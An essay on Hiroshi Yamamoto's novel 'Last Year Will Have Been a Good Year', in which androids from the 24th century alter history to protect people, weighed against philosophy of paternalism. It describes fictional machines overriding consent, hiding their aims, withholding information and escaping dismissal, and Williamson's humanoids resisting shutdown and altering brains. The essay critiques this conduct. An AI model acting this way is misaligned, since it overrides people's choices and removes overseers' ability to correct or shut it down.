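# Hiroshi Yamamoto's novel "Last Year Will Have Been a Good Year" and its androids who protect people without asking them

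## The novel, its author and its title

*Kyonen wa ii toshi ni naru darō* (去年はいい年になるだろう) is a 2010 science fiction novel by the Japanese writer Hiroshi Yamamoto, in which androids who call themselves Guardians arrive from the 24th century to protect people from misfortune. They alter history, and people who receive messages from their future selves find their lives thrown into confusion.

The publisher, PHP, summarized the story in roughly those terms for the paperback. The National Diet Library catalogs the paperback's two volumes separately, as *去年はいい年になるだろう 上* (volume one) and *去年はいい年になるだろう 下* (volume two).

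An android is a robot made to look and behave like a human being. Alternate history is fiction in which past events went differently from those in our world. Often the author assumes the change, such as a lost battle or a king who lived, and no character causes it. PHP gives the book a narrower label, *rekishi kaihen* ("alteration of history"), which fits stories where someone goes back and changes events. A change war is a conflict fought by altering history, often without the knowledge of those who live in it. The phrase goes back to Fritz Leiber's stories of the 1950s. Paternalism, a term from moral and political philosophy, means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. A standard example is a law that fines motorcyclists for riding without a helmet. The term is relevant to the Guardians because they come to protect people, and PHP's summary doesn't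 mention anyone asking them to.

### The author

Yamamoto (1956–2024) came from Kyoto and was active from 1976 in fanzines, the amateur magazines of science fiction fans. In March 1978 the magazine *Kisō Tengai* ran his first professional story, "Stampede", which placed high in a competition for new writers. He then joined a circle of gamers around Hitoshi Yasuda. JonC writes in SF Encyclopedia's entry *Yamamoto Hiroshi* that this arguably distracted him "for two decades from his more serious authorial ambitions".

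The circle became Group SNE, a collective that designed role-playing games and wrote books and magazine articles about them. In a role-playing game, each player speaks and decides for one character, while a referee describes the world and what happens in it. Yamamoto was a founding member, and he played an elf called Deedlit in a *Dungeons and Dragons* campaign run by his colleague Ryō Mizuno. Japanese magazines printed transcripts of the sessions. Mizuno then turned the material into the *Record of Lodoss War* novels, which began appearing in 1988 and were followed by comics and animation. Deedlit became one of the best-known characters in Japanese fantasy.

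His first novel, *Laplace no Ma* ("Laplace's Demon", 1988), was a tie-in to a video game. That year he also published a handbook to H. P. Lovecraft's Cthulhu stories as adapted in a role-playing game. From 1991 he wrote a light fantasy series set in the world of Group SNE's game *Sword World*, with titles such as "I Want to Be a Hero!" and "I Want to Protect You!".

He left Group SNE in 1998. His novel *Kami wa Chinmoku sezu* ("God Is Silent", 2003), about a disaffected girl who joins a religious cult, was the turning point in his career. Some of the conspiracy theories, occult beliefs and prophecies in the story turn out to be less true than the cult supposed, and some more true. Yamamoto knew such ideas from his side work with Togakkai, a group whose books collect and debunk pseudoscience with evident affection for it. He went on writing tie-ins for some years, but according to SF Encyclopedia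 he largely left role-playing games behind after this book.

By 2010, Yamamoto had gone on to write two books on subjects close to the Guardians. *The Stories of Ibis* (2006) has an android narrator. *MM9* (2007) follows a bureau of Japan's meteorological service that protects the public from giant monsters. The bureau deals with attacks much as such a service deals with earthquakes, grading each one on a scale, responding to it and coordinating relief.

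Cayanan (2024), in *Sci-fi Novelist Hiroshi Yamamoto Dies at 68*, reports that Yamamoto had suffered from cerebral infarction, a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel, since 2018. In March 2020, in an afterword to a new edition of his novel *Project Piano*, he told readers to treat the book as his last will and testament as a writer of hard science fiction, the kind that tries to keep to real science. He no longer trusted himself to write another like it. He died of aspiration pneumonia on 29 March 2024.

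### Editions and translations

PHP published the novel in Tokyo in 2010. SF Encyclopedia lists no earlier date, though this doesn't rule out an earlier magazine serialization. In October 2012 PHP reissued the novel in two volumes as a *bunko*, the pocket-sized format (about 15 centimetres tall) that Japanese publishers use for cheap reissues. The first volume has 295 pages and the second 307.

The same encyclopedia's checklist of Yamamoto's works includes English translations of only two books, *The Stories of Ibis* (2010) and *MM9* (2012), both from Haikasoru, the science fiction imprint of the American publisher Viz Media. This novel's absence is a little surprising, because it won the Seiun Award in 2011. In SF Encyclopedia's *Seiun Award*, JonC writes that a win usually guarantees the attention of English-language publishers, and names Haikasoru as one of them. Haikasoru had already published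 Yamamoto, but the book of his it released after the prize was *MM9*, which was then five years old.

### The title

The title is the only sentence of the book accessible to readers who don't know Japanese. *Kyonen* means "last year", and *wa* marks it as the topic. *Ii toshi* means "a good year", and *ni naru* means "become". The final word, *darō*, makes the sentence a conjecture, like "probably" or "I expect" in English.

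The title sounds wrong because of the verb *naru*, "become", which is in the non-past form. Japanese verbs have a past and a non-past form, and the non-past form of a verb of change normally refers to something that has yet to happen. A speaker guessing about a year already over would say *natta darō*, "probably became", or more simply *datta darō*, "probably was". With "next year" in place of "last year", the sentence becomes *rainen wa ii toshi ni naru darō*, an ordinary hope for the new year. In writing, that sentence differs from Yamamoto's title by one character, since 来年, "next year", begins with the character for "come" and 去年, "last year", with the character for "leave".

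Time travel makes sense of the title. Suppose a woman in 2002 is about to travel to 2001 to prevent an accident. The year 2001 is over, but her visit to it is still in her own future. Before she leaves, she can say that last year will probably become a good year, and mean it literally. The word "become" implies that last year is not good as it stands and that somebody has to change it, so the sentence would make no sense from a traveler who could only watch the past.

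It is possible, but less likely, that the title means only that later events will make last year look good, as losing a job can look lucky once a better one turns up. Japanese has plainer ways to say that, and the reading is hardly necessary for a novel about androids who alter history.

No English translation conveys the full meaning of the title. JonC translates it as "Last Year Should Be a Good Year" in the entry on Yamamoto and as "Last Year Might Be a Good One" in the entry on the award. "Should" conveys expectation but also suggests obligation, which *darō* does not, though that meaning suits a story about androids who think people ought to have been spared their misfortunes. "Might" is too weak, since Japanese has another expression, *kamoshirenai*, for a bare possibility. Both versions drop "become". "Last Year Will Have Been a Good Year" restores the future, but English speakers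 also use "will have" to guess about the past, as in "they will have landed by now", so a reader may not suspect time travel. "Last Year Will Probably Become a Good Year" is the closest translation but the clumsiest.

去年 means only "last year", so "Next Year Will Be a Good Year" is wrong, though it would be the smoothest translation. A translator who writes "next year" corrects what looks like a slip but loses the idea of the book.

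The spelling in Roman letters varies too. The National Diet Library records the reading in Japanese phonetic script, which is romanized as "Kyonen wa ii toshi ni naru darō", with a short *o* in the first word. SF Encyclopedia has *Kyōnen*, with a long *o*, and *ii-nen* instead of *ii toshi*. The long *o* makes the first word a different one, 凶年, a year of bad harvests or ill fortune, so the misspelled title would mean that a bad year will probably become a good one.

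### The Seiun Award and the critics

The novel won the 42nd Seiun Award for the best long work of Japanese science fiction in 2011. Loo, in *Fullmetal Alchemist Manga Wins at Japan Sci-Fi Con*, reported the result before a ceremony on 3 September at that year's national science fiction convention in Shizuoka. Voters also chose the comic *Fullmetal Alchemist* and Japan's space agency, for its asteroid probe Hayabusa, among other winners that year.

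*Seiun* means "nebula", and the award takes its name from a magazine that published a single issue in 1954. It has no connection with the American Nebula Award, which professional writers give to one another. Members of the annual convention choose the winners, as with the Hugo Awards in the English-speaking world. A federation of fan groups draws up a list of recommendations, but voters may add any other eligible work and don't have to give reasons for their choices. The award therefore measures how much a book pleased committed fans.

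JonC partly explains the win by saying that Yamamoto's gaming colleagues and earlier readers followed him into his later career and formed "an appreciative new market and awards-voting bloc for his more personal novels". That is plausible. A man who had spent twenty years in games and fan magazines would have had many friends among the people who attend conventions, and a write-in ballot suits a loyal following. But JonC gives no vote counts, and the list of past winners in SF Encyclopedia fits the idea only loosely. The award goes to work from roughly the previous year. In 2004, when "God Is Silent" was the recent book, the prize for a novel went to Issui Ogawa. In 2007, the year after *The Stories of Ibis*, it went to Sakyō Komatsu, and in 2008, the year after *MM9*, to Hiro Arikawa. If the bloc could win the prize for a book by itself, it would probably have done so in one of those years.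 It may well have helped in 2011, but it does not explain why this novel won when the earlier ones had not.

The novel's publisher, PHP, also lacked Hayakawa Shobō's record of Seiun Awards. So many of the awards go to Hayakawa's books, or to stories from its *S-F Magazine*, that JonC imagines a cynic renaming them the Hayakawa Awards. JonC attributes Yamamoto's long wait for an award to the Japanese market, where his output was "notable but unremarkable"; elsewhere, such a productive and varied writer might have been a regular at award ceremonies for decades.

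JonC discusses the book itself briefly and, on balance, admiringly. JonC places it in the mood that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and singles out a long sequence about that day, which soon departs from the events we know. To JonC, this subtly suggests that our own reality is fragile and open to alteration. JonC praises this literary effect but doesn't judge whether the Guardians are right to act as they do. PHP called the novel "moving" on the second paperback volume, but a publisher's blurb is poor evidence of how readers took it.

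The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan gave Yamamoto a posthumous Contribution Award for his lifetime's work. File 770's *45th Japan SF Grand Prize* lists him as a recipient alongside the comics artist Kazuo Umezu and the translator Haruya Sumiya.

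## How the androids change the past

The Guardians travel from the 24th century to roughly the reader's own time, three or four hundred years earlier. PHP's summary of the first volume uses the word *fukō* for misfortune, which covers unhappiness as well as bad luck, so it can mean a bereavement or a failed business as easily as a war. PHP writes "Guardian" as the English word spelled phonetically, which suggests a protector more than the legal guardian of a child, for whom Japanese has a separate term.

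JonC's account in SF Encyclopedia is harsher, with the androids invading the world, and America above all, "determined to stop contemporary conflicts and terrorism". The two accounts are compatible, since war and terrorism cause plenty of *fukō*. But PHP writes only that the androids "came", while "invade" implies that no government invited them and that none could keep them out. Neither account names the androids' makers, lists the wars and accidents they stop, describes their weapons or mentions anything they refuse to do.

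The emphasis on America is pointed for a 2010 book. The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003, partly on the ground that waiting for a future attack was too dangerous, and the evidence for that threat turned out to be wrong. In the novel, a stronger power invades the United States to stop violence, but these invaders come from the future and should know what will happen. JonC doesn't draw this parallel.

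In Yamamoto's earlier android book, *The Stories of Ibis*, an android tells stories to one of the last 25 million humans. JonC describes the book's machines as trying to save mankind after it has already doomed itself. But the Guardians can travel in time, so they can begin the rescue before the damage happens.

### 11 September 2001

In the real attacks of 11 September 2001, hijackers flew one airliner into the north tower of the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 in the morning and another into the south tower at 9:03. A third hit the Pentagon, and a fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Many people in Japan saw the second plane hit on live television, just after the ten o'clock evening news began. A Japanese reader in 2010 would have remembered the order of events well, and Yamamoto's long sequence about the day depends on that memory.

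At first the sequence reads as a record of the attacks, but JonC writes that it is "soon revealed as a Fabulation", a critics' term for fiction that undermines the reader's trust in the solidity of the world it describes. Because the sequence is long, much of it presumably takes place after the reader has realized that these are not the real events of that September. JonC doesn't identify the detail that reveals this or say how many of the attacks still succeed.

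By the time the reader notices, the novel's events have "already deviated" from those in our world, so the cause of the change lies earlier. Science fiction readers call such a cause a jonbar point. SF Encyclopedia's *Jonbar Point* traces the name to Jack Williamson's *The Legion of Time* (1938), in which a small boy, John Barr, picks up either a magnet or a pebble. If he picks up the magnet, he grows up to be a scientist and the good future empire of Jonbar eventually comes into being, but if he picks up the pebble, he remains obscure and the world goes to Jonbar's wicked rival, Gyronchi. Williamson shows the reader the decisive moment, while Yamamoto lets the reader pass it unawares and learn of it afterwards.

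People inside a changed history cannot compare it with the original, as a reader who remembers 2001 can. If the September 11 hijackers had been arrested the night before, a passenger on one of the targeted flights to Los Angeles would have landed, collected a suitcase and had no reason to think of the day again. If an android then explained what the arrests had prevented, the passenger would have to take its word for it.

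JonC reads the sequence as a hint that our own reality can be altered and that the war across time has already begun. This reading is logical up to a point. If a change in history leaves no trace for the people living in it, then the lack of any trace in our world is not evidence either way about whether somebody has changed it. The sequence is better at unsettling readers than at supporting an argument.

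### Replacing a history or starting another

A story in which travelers change the past needs a rule for what happens to the original history. Under one common rule, the new history replaces it, so the attacks that the travelers prevent never happened and no one mourns their victims. Under the other, the change starts a separate history alongside the first. SF Encyclopedia's *Alternate History* describes many stories of the second type, in which several histories exist at once in parallel worlds that sometimes interact.

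The Guardians save the very people who died only if they replace history. If they start a second history instead, those people remain dead in the first, and the androids have created another world in which people just like them live on. That might still be worth doing, but it wouldn't help a widow in the first world.

Neither PHP nor JonC states whether the androids replace the original history or create a second one beside it, but several clues favor replacement. PHP's summary of the second volume uses the verb *kaihen suru*, "alter" or "rewrite", which normally means changing something that already exists. JonC calls our reality "frangible", or breakable, and creating another reality beside ours would not break it. The title also fits replacement better, since the speaker expects last year itself to become good, and a good year in some other world would leave last year as bad as before.

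The androids' survival is a sizable point against replacement. By altering the early 21st century, they should prevent the version of the 24th century that built them and sent them back, yet they don't vanish after their first success. This makes sense if the histories are separate, because the future they came from still exists. If the new history replaces the old one, the author has to exempt travelers from the changes they cause, as many authors do without much explanation. The only clues for replacement are a blurb's verb, a critic's adjective and a title, and a novelist could easily let characters believe in one rule until they discover the other.

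Fritz Leiber used a stranger rule in his 1958 story "Try and Change the Past", where history can be changed slightly but resists. Library of America (2012) describes the story as one of several made from ideas left over after his novel *The Big Time*. In it, a man goes back to prevent his own death by gunshot. He gets the gun out of the way, but a tiny meteorite strikes him where the bullet would have. Under this rule, guardians could stop a hijacking and still lose the passengers to something else that afternoon. JonC reports no such resistance in Yamamoto's novel, where events depart from ours quickly and permanently.

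### Why the androids' knowledge runs out

The Guardians' great advantage is knowing what will happen. Each time they prevent something, they lose part of that knowledge, because their records describe a history in which they didn't intervene. This problem follows from the premise, but PHP and JonC don't mention it, so the following example is analysis rather than plot.

If the androids arrived in the summer of 2001 with a complete record of the next ten years and stopped all four hijackings, the American bombing of Afghanistan that began on 7 October would not happen, because it was a direct response to the attacks. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is harder to judge. The American government had wanted Saddam Hussein gone for years, but without the attacks it might never have found the support for a war. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and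 a statement in the bombers' name presented the bombings as revenge for Spain's part in those wars. Without the wars, the plot might never form, or the same men might choose another city in another month, and androids who relied on the record to guard the trains in Madrid would be in the wrong place.

Stopping a hijacking doesn't affect a fault under the sea, so the entry for the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 stays accurate practically to the minute. But not all the same people would be on the beaches that morning, and the androids would need to warn whoever was there.

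A little arithmetic shows how fast the rest of the record goes. Say that each intervention leaves 90 percent of the accurate entries about later human affairs still accurate. After *n* interventions, the accurate share is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

accurate share = 0.9ⁿ

If each intervention leaves 90 percent of the reliable entries in the androids' historical record intact, 48 percent remain after seven interventions and just under 10 percent after twenty-two. The 90 percent figure is made up, and preventing a car crash would spoil far less of the record than preventing a war. But at any fixed rate of loss, androids who keep intervening end up with almost no reliable entries.

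An outdated record also misleads the androids in two ways. They may prepare for an attack that never comes, which mostly wastes their time. Much worse, somebody in the new history may plan an attack that nobody planned in the old one. Because the record has no entry for it, the people the androids came to protect may die without warning.

The androids could interfere as little as possible, which would disturb less of the record, at least at first. In Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity* (1955), time police calculate where a small push will have the largest effect. SF Encyclopedia gives the example of a brief delay, caused by minor sabotage, that eliminates a war in the following century. The androids could instead do everything at once, while the record is still accurate, and arrest every future bomber in the same week. Or they could stop relying on the record and stay on as a police force,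 watching people closely enough to make up for what they no longer know in advance. JonC's word "invaded" fits either of these last two approaches better than it fits minor sabotage, but it hardly settles which approach the Guardians choose.

The androids seem to make more than one change. In many alternate histories, history diverges at a single moment, as with John Barr's magnet. SF Encyclopedia notes that some authors instead make history diverge through a series of smaller changes, citing Stephen Baxter's four *Time's Tapestry* novels. Androids who set out to stop wars and terrorism in general belong with the second group. They would have to deal with the results of each change before making the next.

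### Messages from future selves

In the second volume, the disturbance reaches individual lives. People receive messages from their future selves, and PHP describes the effect with the verb *honrō suru*, which a Japanese writer might use of waves tossing a small boat or of someone toying with another person's feelings. So the messages are not purely helpful, which seems odd at first, because nobody knows a person's life better than the same person twenty years later, and few people have more reason to give honest advice.

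The trouble probably comes from the changes to history. If the older self wrote from the original future, the reader will never become the person who wrote the message, because the androids have already changed the course of the reader's life. PHP doesn't say this explicitly, but it follows if the messages come from the same future as the androids' records. The reader would then have to work out which parts still apply.

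A woman of thirty might get a letter from herself at fifty. Her older self warns her about an inherited heart condition, which she still has, so the warning may save her life. She also writes that the colleague the younger woman is about to marry will turn out to be cruel. That is probably still true, since stopping a war on another continent doesn't improve his character. Then she describes their daughter, born in 2005, who was the best thing in her life. The younger woman now has reason to grieve for this girl, who will almost certainly never exist. She won't have a child with the man if she heeds the warning about him, and even if she marries him, she will almost certainly have a different child, because the girl's birth depended on a particular egg and sperm meeting on a particular day.

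The letters would affect whole households. A husband who receives no letter when his wife does may well conclude that he didn't live long enough to write one. A couple who had never thought of separating may read that they did, and begin to watch each other for the reasons. These examples are invented, but they show what private life can add to a plot about wars and terrorism. When the androids stop a war, most of the people they save never learn that they were among those saved, whereas a person who receives a message from their future self knows exactly what they have gained and lost through the change.

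The messages also give ordinary people a source of information about the lost history besides what the androids tell them. How independent that source is depends on who delivers the messages. The androids are the only time travelers in PHP's summaries, so they are the most likely to deliver them, and they could withhold some. A woman who received the warning about her heart but not the page about her daughter would make a different decision without knowing that anything was missing.

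### The change war

According to JonC, the androids' campaign against war and terrorism is one operation in a much wider change war, and its precise aims and consequences are hidden from the people of the present. PHP's summaries don't mention this. The Guardians may be sincere in their stated purpose of protecting people and still have a further reason for doing so, just as an army may evacuate a village both out of concern for the villagers and because it needs the road.

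According to SF Encyclopedia's *Changewar*, each side in such a war tries to make its own version of history prevail. This is a further reason to suspect that Yamamoto's novel follows the rule of replacement, because if every version could exist alongside the others, neither side would need to defeat the other to get the history it wanted. Williamson's two empires, for example, fight over a boy's choice because only one of them can come into being.

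Secrecy was part of the idea from the start. Leiber called his two sides the Spiders and the Snakes, and Library of America quotes him as wanting them "mysterious and unpleasant, as major powers always are". Both sides recruit people by snatching them out of time just before they die. The recruits can hardly check whether the victory they fight for would be worth having, because it lies "a billion or more years from now", according to a passage from *The Big Time* quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *changewar* entry.

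Leiber's soldiers know that there is a war, but people of the present in Yamamoto's novel see only androids stopping violence. They can't tell whether a particular rescue was the purpose of an operation or a side effect. They also can't tell whether the Guardians let a disaster happen because their records had gone out of date or because the disaster suited them. JonC doesn't name an opposing side or reveal what the war is for.

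### The ending

According to PHP's summary, a "further shock" follows the messages. PHP doesn't reveal what the shock is or whether the Guardians' project survives it, and JonC doesn't describe the ending. The shock could be the discovery of the change war, which would upset everything people had believed about their protectors, but JonC writes that the September 11 sequence already hints at the war.

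## Whether the androids may protect people who have not agreed

JonC and PHP describe what the Guardians do, but not how the Guardians justify it or how anyone in the novel answers them. Any judgment of the androids therefore has to rely on arguments from moral philosophy, and Yamamoto's characters may well argue differently.

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact definition of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and do so only because they believe it will make the person better off. The person need not have refused. Most people living in an altered history don't know what is going on, so they haven't consented.

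### Hijackers, climbers and governments

Suppose the androids arrest a hijacker the night before his flight. They restrict his liberty without his consent, but they do it to protect the passengers, not him, so this isn't paternalism. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill allowed such acts in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle permits society to use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The passengers have no complaint, since the androids take nothing from them.

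The timing of the arrest is harder to defend. Mill accepted that governments may prevent crimes as well as punish them, but warned that the power to prevent is easier to abuse. Police who arrested a hijacker on 10 September 2001 might find knives and plane tickets. If the androids arrest him in 1995, he may not have thought of the plot yet, and a court would have only the androids' word. They might not need to arrest him at all, since stronger cockpit doors could have kept the hijackers from the controls.

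Suppose a woman sets out alone to climb a mountain in winter, and the androids' record shows that an avalanche will kill her that afternoon. Nobody else is in danger, so carrying her back to her car would be paternalism in the full sense. Whether it is wrong depends partly on what she knows. Dworkin retells Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, adding that the man speaks only Japanese, so a bystander can't warn him. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. If the androids can speak to the climber, they don't need to hold her. They can tell her about the avalanche, and she will almost certainly go home.

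The androids' foreknowledge makes soft paternalism less limited than it sounds. According to *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998), the soft version permits interference only when a person's choice was not substantially voluntary. The climber knew that avalanches kill people, but not that one would kill her that day. If this gap in her knowledge makes her choice less than voluntary, the same is true of every choice that turns out badly, and the androids could interrupt a wedding or a bank loan for the same reason. It is better to tell a person the fact she lacks and then let her choose. In private life, then, the Guardians could do little more than warn people, and private life accounts for much of what PHP's word *fukō* covers.

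Even a warning can be paternalistic if the androids edit it. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a more recent paper, defines paternalism more broadly, to include interference with a person's decision-making as well as with their liberty. If an android withheld the page about the daughter from a letter to a woman from her future self, the woman would still be free to do as she liked, but the android would have made much of the decision for her.

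Actions against governments are harder to classify. Neither JonC nor PHP mentions disarmament, but it is hard to see how the androids could stop wars without it. If they disabled the American air force in 2003, they would protect Iraqis from bombs, as the harm principle allows, but they would also take away the defenses of many Americans who had no wish to bomb anyone. The androids might answer that this was for the Americans' own good, since thousands of them would otherwise die in Iraq. Dworkin's definition fits badly because it requires the androids to act only for the good of the person they interfere with, and they have other reasons too. He raises this difficulty himself with the example of a legislature that passes a law for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough.

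Different Americans have different complaints against the androids. Under Mill's harm principle, a general whom the androids stop from bombing a city has no valid complaint. A volunteer who wanted to fight and knew the risks has something like the climber's complaint. Most citizens would complain that they are entitled to a say in how their country defends itself, which neither the harm principle nor the definition of paternalism covers.

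Mill made one exception that the androids might invoke. He thought despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement, and for much of his life he worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Androids from the 24th century might see the people of 2001 as barbarians. But Mill confined the exception to societies that free and equal discussion could not yet improve. The people of 2001 were capable of such discussion, and androids who conceal their aims have not tried discussing them openly.

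### The case for acting without consent

The Guardians have an argument that no human paternalist has had, because they know from their records who will be harmed. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets burdens every rider, though most would never have crashed. The Guardians could protect only the riders who would crash and leave the rest alone, at least while their records are accurate.

They can also say that the people they save would agree. Hardly anyone at a desk in the north tower at 8:45 that morning would have turned down a rescue. Some philosophers think such hypothetical agreement can justify paternalism if everyone would give it with suitable knowledge and motives. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin started from Mill's principle but allowed more paternalism than Mill did. He compared some paternalistic rules to an insurance policy that sensible people would take out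 against their own dangerous and irreversible decisions. Odysseus protects himself in this way when he orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release.

People would also die while the androids waited for permission. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, or some 3,500 a month, which is more than died in the September 11 attacks. If the androids spent a month asking Americans for permission to prevent car crashes, about 3,500 people would die in crashes during that month.

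### Three objections and the replies to them

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (no relation to Gerald) argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Suppose a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know what it was worth. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. If people would have agreed to a rescue, that is good evidence that it benefits them, but they still haven't given permission.

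The androids could reply that surgeons operate on unconscious patients without their consent. That seems right for a person with minutes to live. But surgeons go ahead because the patient can't answer, and most people in 2001 can. Time travelers have even less excuse for haste, because they choose when to arrive. They could come in 1999 and spend two years asking. The androids might answer that people die in 1999 too, and that a public debate would alert the hijackers. The second point is fair, but the androids never needed the passengers' consent to stop the hijackers. The need for secrecy doesn't excuse them from asking the climber, or everyone else once the planes are safe.

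A second objection is that the people of the present don't know the aims of the change war, and it is hard to agree to a plan without knowing its purpose. The androids might reply that police keep raids secret and that patients consent to operations they barely understand, but a patient knows what the operation is for and can ask another doctor. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin discusses a similar problem with "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that steer people toward what is good for them. He suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if the person would reject it on learning of it and it would then stop working. By that test, it matters whether people would still accept the Guardians if they knew that a rescue was also a move in a war. A mother whose child survived might not care, but others would, and the androids may keep the war's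 aims secret because they expect those people to object.

The war also casts doubt on the androids' claim to be paternalists. Suber (1999) explains in *Paternalism* that paternalism is controversial because its end is benevolent and its means are coercive. If the Guardians save a town only because their side needs it, they are still coercing its people, but not out of benevolence.

The third objection is that nobody can dismiss the protectors. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. On this view, the Guardians take away people's freedom on the day they arrive, before they have stopped anyone from doing anything. The androids could reply that many countries have judges whom voters can't dismiss, and that a majority with the power to expel the Guardians could use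 it to restart a war against a minority. This reply has some force, but voters can change the laws that judges apply, and there are ways to remove a judge who takes bribes. The androids will also make mistakes once their records go out of date, and nobody could make them correct one. This is the most serious objection because it would hold even if the androids were sincere and everyone had welcomed them at first.

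Developers of real AI systems now publish rules on some of these points. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company wrote that its models could discuss any idea so long as they did not cause significant harm "to the user or others". This limit goes further than Mill, who would have left out the user. The version of October 2026 makes human agency one of its five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage directly relevant to hypothetical consent. A model may help users reflect on a choice they might regret, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide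 as a decision they have already made. It should also support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. The Guardians, as JonC and PHP describe them, would struggle to follow either rule.

### People who will never be born

So far the question has been about people who are alive when the androids arrive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the English philosopher Derek Parfit raised a puzzle about people born later, which he called the non-identity problem. Which child a couple has depends on when they conceive. A large change in policy alters when people meet and conceive, so after a century or two the population is entirely different from what it would have been. If a nation uses up its resources and leaves its descendants poorer, they can't say that they would have been better off under a thriftier policy, because under that policy they would not exist. If their lives are worth living,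 it is hard to say whom the nation has harmed.

The puzzle limits what the Guardians can achieve. After a change as large as the prevention of the September 11 attacks, most of the babies conceived a few years later would probably be different ones. Suppose the record shows that a man born in 2010 will drown in 2040. Changing 2001 doesn't save him from drowning, because somebody else is born in his place, and the record contains nothing about how that person will die. The androids can use their foreknowledge to rescue only people who have already been born or conceived when the androids arrive.

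The androids' effect on the man himself depends on how time travel works in the novel. If they have started a second history, he still lives and drowns in the first one, so they have neither helped nor harmed him.

If the androids have replaced the first history, then on one view a man who lived in it may now never exist, like the children a couple decides not to have, and there is nobody for the androids to wrong or to ask. But the androids come from a century in which he had already lived, and their records may contain his name, his job and the date of his death. From their point of view, they have removed a life that took place, which seems closer to killing him than to preventing his conception.

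The second view makes sense only if one whole history can come after another, so that he existed "before" a change that happens nine years before his birth. Yamamoto's title depends on the same idea, even though it sounds like nonsense, so the title slightly supports the reading that is worse for the androids.

At 130 million births a year, the original history would have produced nearly 40 billion people in the next three centuries. A similar number might live in the new one. Parfit thought that in a choice between two such futures, it should make no difference that different people live in each. On that view, the androids have acted well if the people of the new history have better lives. A reader who thinks that the lost people once existed will find this cold. If hypothetical consent counts for the passengers on the planes, it should also count for the lost people, and few of them would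 have agreed to the plan if someone had explained it.

### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson, who invented Jonbar, also wrote the classic story of protectors who go too far. In "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services free. They follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they are better than people at every job. Soon they forbid people to drive or do anything else dangerous. They also count unhappiness as a harm, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

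Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His earlier discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he built the humanoids to stop people from doing such a thing again. He made it impossible for humans to interfere with them so that nobody could turn them into weapons, which means he can't switch them off either. He tries to destroy the machinery that controls them but fails, and they operate on him. He wakes up cheerful, with no memory of inventing them. Underhill, afraid of the same operation, pretends to be happy and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

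The humanoids and the Guardians both set out to end war, and people can't send either of them away. The main difference is what they know. The humanoids can't tell which driver will crash, so they don't let anyone drive. The Guardians could save the same number of lives by stopping one driver on one evening, which takes away much less freedom. But once their records run out, they would no longer know which driver will crash, and they would have to behave like the humanoids if they still wanted to prevent every crash.

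Some of Williamson's characters welcome the humanoids, so the story also bears on whether actual consent would justify their protection. Mill argued that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all later freedom. The same argument applies to accepting protectors who can never be sent away. Even a unanimous vote to admit them would bind people who later changed their minds and children who never had a vote.

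Another common defense of paternalism is that people will be grateful afterwards. Parents rely on it when they make a child go to school, usually with good reason. But after his operation, Sledge is grateful only because the humanoids have changed his brain, so his gratitude is no evidence that they were right. The Guardians would get a similar result without surgery, because after a few decades most of the people judging them would owe their existence to the change.

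JonC doesn't mention Williamson in the entry on Yamamoto, and the likeness between the two stories is no proof of influence.

### The Stories of Ibis

Yamamoto had already written about machines that try to save people who distrust them. In *The Stories of Ibis*, androids and robots have their own cities and civilization, while people live in small communities and raid the machines' supply trucks, according to Skulls in the Stars' *The Stories of Ibis, by Hiroshi Yamamoto* (2018). A wandering storyteller who has grown up hating robots attacks the android Ibis and is injured in the fight. She takes him to a hospital and, while he recovers, offers to tell him stories. He is suspicious but agrees to listen.

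Her methods are much milder than the humanoids', but they involve some coercion. The machines meant to capture him so that he could carry the truth about their history back to the human villages, and he is in a hospital bed when he agrees to listen. Still, the plan depends on him believing her and choosing to repeat what he has heard. This is like holding a man back from the bridge long enough to explain the damage. The machines could presumably overrun the villages, but they try to change what people believe about them instead.

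In one of the stories, Shion, an android who works in a Japanese nursing home, concludes after months with the residents that all human beings have dementia. Severe dementia is one of the usual grounds for letting someone else decide on a person's behalf. If Shion is right, no human being's consent or refusal need count for much, and the androids could do as they pleased for our own good. But when a resident threatens suicide, Shion talks the resident out of it. Shion keeps trying to persuade people despite having a very low opinion of their judgment.

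A critic in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2023) finds the book's hope for the future sincere, and sums it up as the idea that humans and machines can't understand each other but can live together. But the critic also sees a hidden condition, that people are imperfect and AI is perfect, and calls the book's attitude to AI a kind of worship. This is a good objection, since Ibis's patience is reassuring mainly because the reader comes to trust her, and the storyteller has few ways to check what she tells him.

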